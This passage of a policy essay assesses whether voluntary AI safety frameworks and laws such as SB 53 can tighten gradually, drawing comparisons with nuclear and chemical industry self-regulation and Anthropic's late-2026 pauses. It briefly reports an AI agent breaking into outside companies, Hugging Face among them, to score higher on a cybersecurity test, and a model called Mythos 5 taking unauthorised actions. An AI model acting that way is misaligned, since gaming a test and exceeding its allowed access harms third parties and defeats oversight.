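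That is blunter than anything the public learned about Peach Bottom from INPO in 1986. But METR had access only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could also decline another evaluation, since no American law yet gives evaluators a right of access.

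### The cost of breaking a promise

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's law sets the same maximum for a first violation. Both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A $1 million fine could embarrass the company but could not outweigh the profit from an early release.

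The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. How much this deters developers depends on whether the European Commission uses its power to fine them. The Commission took three years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

The American accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks little beyond its reputation and its standing with officials. The strongest sanctions so far have come from outside any code, such as the June restrictions, which kept products off the market. A court could also make a developer pay for harm if the developer failed to take reasonable care. Amodei argues that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits over such harm.

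Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day it announced a delay to its next model, Ortutay notes. One day's price proves little, especially 11 days after the company's first day of trading and amid rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will force a developer to release every model as soon as it can.

### Do developers suffer for each other's failures?

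Nuclear operators policed one another because a single accident could close every plant. AI developers have some experience of such shared consequences. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June because it feared their hacking ability, and within two weeks OpenAI had to limit its own release.

A month later, an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security,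 reliability and privacy teams, and set security conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

These pauses are weaker evidence of a shared fate than they look, because each company was responding largely to its own incidents. AI developers also compete for the same customers, so one can gain when a rival slows down, whereas a power company in Ohio gained nothing when Peach Bottom closed. When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, an analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not slow down too, it would probably reach human-level AI first (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). AI developers also have no mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's.

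### Who controls the revisions

Developers still revise their own frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen a rule unnoticed, but the state cannot reject a new version for being weaker.

Independent experts wrote the EU code's commitments in a process organised by the Commission, and no single developer can edit them, though each signatory still writes its own framework within them. The accord leaves more to the companies. Officials helped to settle the dates, but the minimum standards due in January are the companies' internal ones. Outside control of the text is the condition, of the five, that American developers have changed least, and Zhu's count of weakened commitments gives some idea of what happens without it.

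### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several measures that news reports tended to merge. They restrict different things.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release | Wide release of new advanced models, until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use | Models already on sale; by its wording, limited releases and use inside the company |
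| Training delay | The start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the next model. It moves from November to January, or later if safety progress is unsatisfactory | Other research and development |
| Waiting period | Using a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research to make later models more capable, for 14 days | Other uses of the model |

*Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) gives the condition for ending the release pause, and Ortutay and Lotz give the details of the other measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that customers keep access to the current models. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its model-building teams to work such as alignment.

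The exception for internal use matters because a developer can benefit from a model without selling it. In August Anthropic disclosed a model, called Model 2, that it used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. A pause on general release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less about a model that speeds up the development of its successor or one that thieves could steal from the company's servers.

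The other two measures target those risks but are short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, a 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this setback. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a delay can reduce a company's lead and still give society very little time.

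### Voluntary tightening or a response to pressure?

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. No law required any of these steps. The company had also paused some training in the summer and called for a slower pace in September, before the autumn's criticism peaked.

Yet Anthropic was under considerable pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company in recent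 months, and a Democratic Congress was about to take office.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most, and it may not matter much for the incrementalist claim, because codes in other industries usually tightened under pressure too. Whether the change outlasts the pressure matters more. Anthropic can end the pause when it judges its own systems good enough, and its written policy did not change. Anthropic has therefore tightened its conduct, at some sacrifice, but not yet its code. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. They would be harder to reverse quietly if Anthropic published a condition for resuming releases that an outside evaluator could check.

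### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei also outlined a law with five parts, which Lifland quotes at length:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
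- **Evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

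This package would supply most of what the frameworks lack. It would make evaluation compulsory rather than by invitation, and put a public authority in charge of the waiting period. Parekh argues that the testing and pacing rules together come close to a licence to train. The pacing rule is in effect an if-then commitment written into law, and it would have the same problem with inconclusive tests that Anthropic had with its own thresholds. Lifland would rather limit the computing power developers may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

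The proposals are also stricter than Anthropic's current practice. Its waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to impose. A company that expects its rivals to take advantage of a longer wait has a reason to ask for a law and keep its own wait shorter in the meantime. Critics may reasonably reply that advocating a law requires little of the company until Congress takes it up.

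### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Earlier codes had time to mature. Nearly nine years passed between the Three Mile Island accident and INPO's letter demanding new management at Philadelphia Electric, and more than a decade between the carmakers' promise and the law that replaced it. If frontier AI frameworks took as long as Responsible Care to make certification compulsory, they would do so in 2039. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the acceleration of AI since the summer as one reason to slow down. AI institutions have moved faster than those in the chemical industry, as the accord's deadlines show, but they have to keep up with a technology that is speeding up.

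Foreign competition also matters more for AI than it did for chemicals. A chemical company could install a filter without giving China an important advantage over the United States, whereas American developers and officials treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Anthropic has also warned that a coordinated pause would be hard to verify because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). Lifland, by contrast, argues that if making AI safe takes many years, no American lead is long enough, so governments should seek an international agreement now.

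Other industries learned from disasters. After Bhopal, the chemical industry and its critics could still write better rules, but the worst outcomes that AI developers describe would leave no such opportunity. People can still learn from smaller incidents, and those of July 2026 led to training pauses and an employee petition to slow development. Anyone relying on gradual tightening has to hope that enough such incidents come before a catastrophe and resemble it closely enough to be useful.

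Results are also harder to measure for AI. Regulators could see from a single number that the carmakers were falling behind, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. A developer can therefore miss its goals without the public, or even its own staff, knowing for sure.

Some differences favour the incrementalists. Six companies signed the accord, compared with 26 nuclear operators in INPO and about 160 chemical companies in Responsible Care. A small group can settle dates in one meeting, and each member can watch the others. But Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among the six, and they could free ride on a rule that binds only the signatories.

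AI companies also employ many people who care about the risks. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed the July petition, and one of them, Leo Gao, compared a future surge in AI's abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Employees with rare skills can put more pressure on a company than most of its customers can. Amodei believes recruits spread good practices between rivals, and the chemical industry had nothing quite like that. Resignations can weaken the pressure from inside, though. A departing researcher draws attention to a problem but leaves one fewer person at the company to object to the next decision.

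The most unusual difference is that some leading developers are asking for limits, whereas European carmakers fought theirs. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf does not think this settles who should set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage. The proposal may still be sincere and right, but this is a good reason to have somebody else write the details.

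Developers also disagree about enforcement. On the day Amodei called for an agency that could stop a training run, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. As Parekh points out, they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training its most capable models in September, so it too has been willing to slow down on its own terms.
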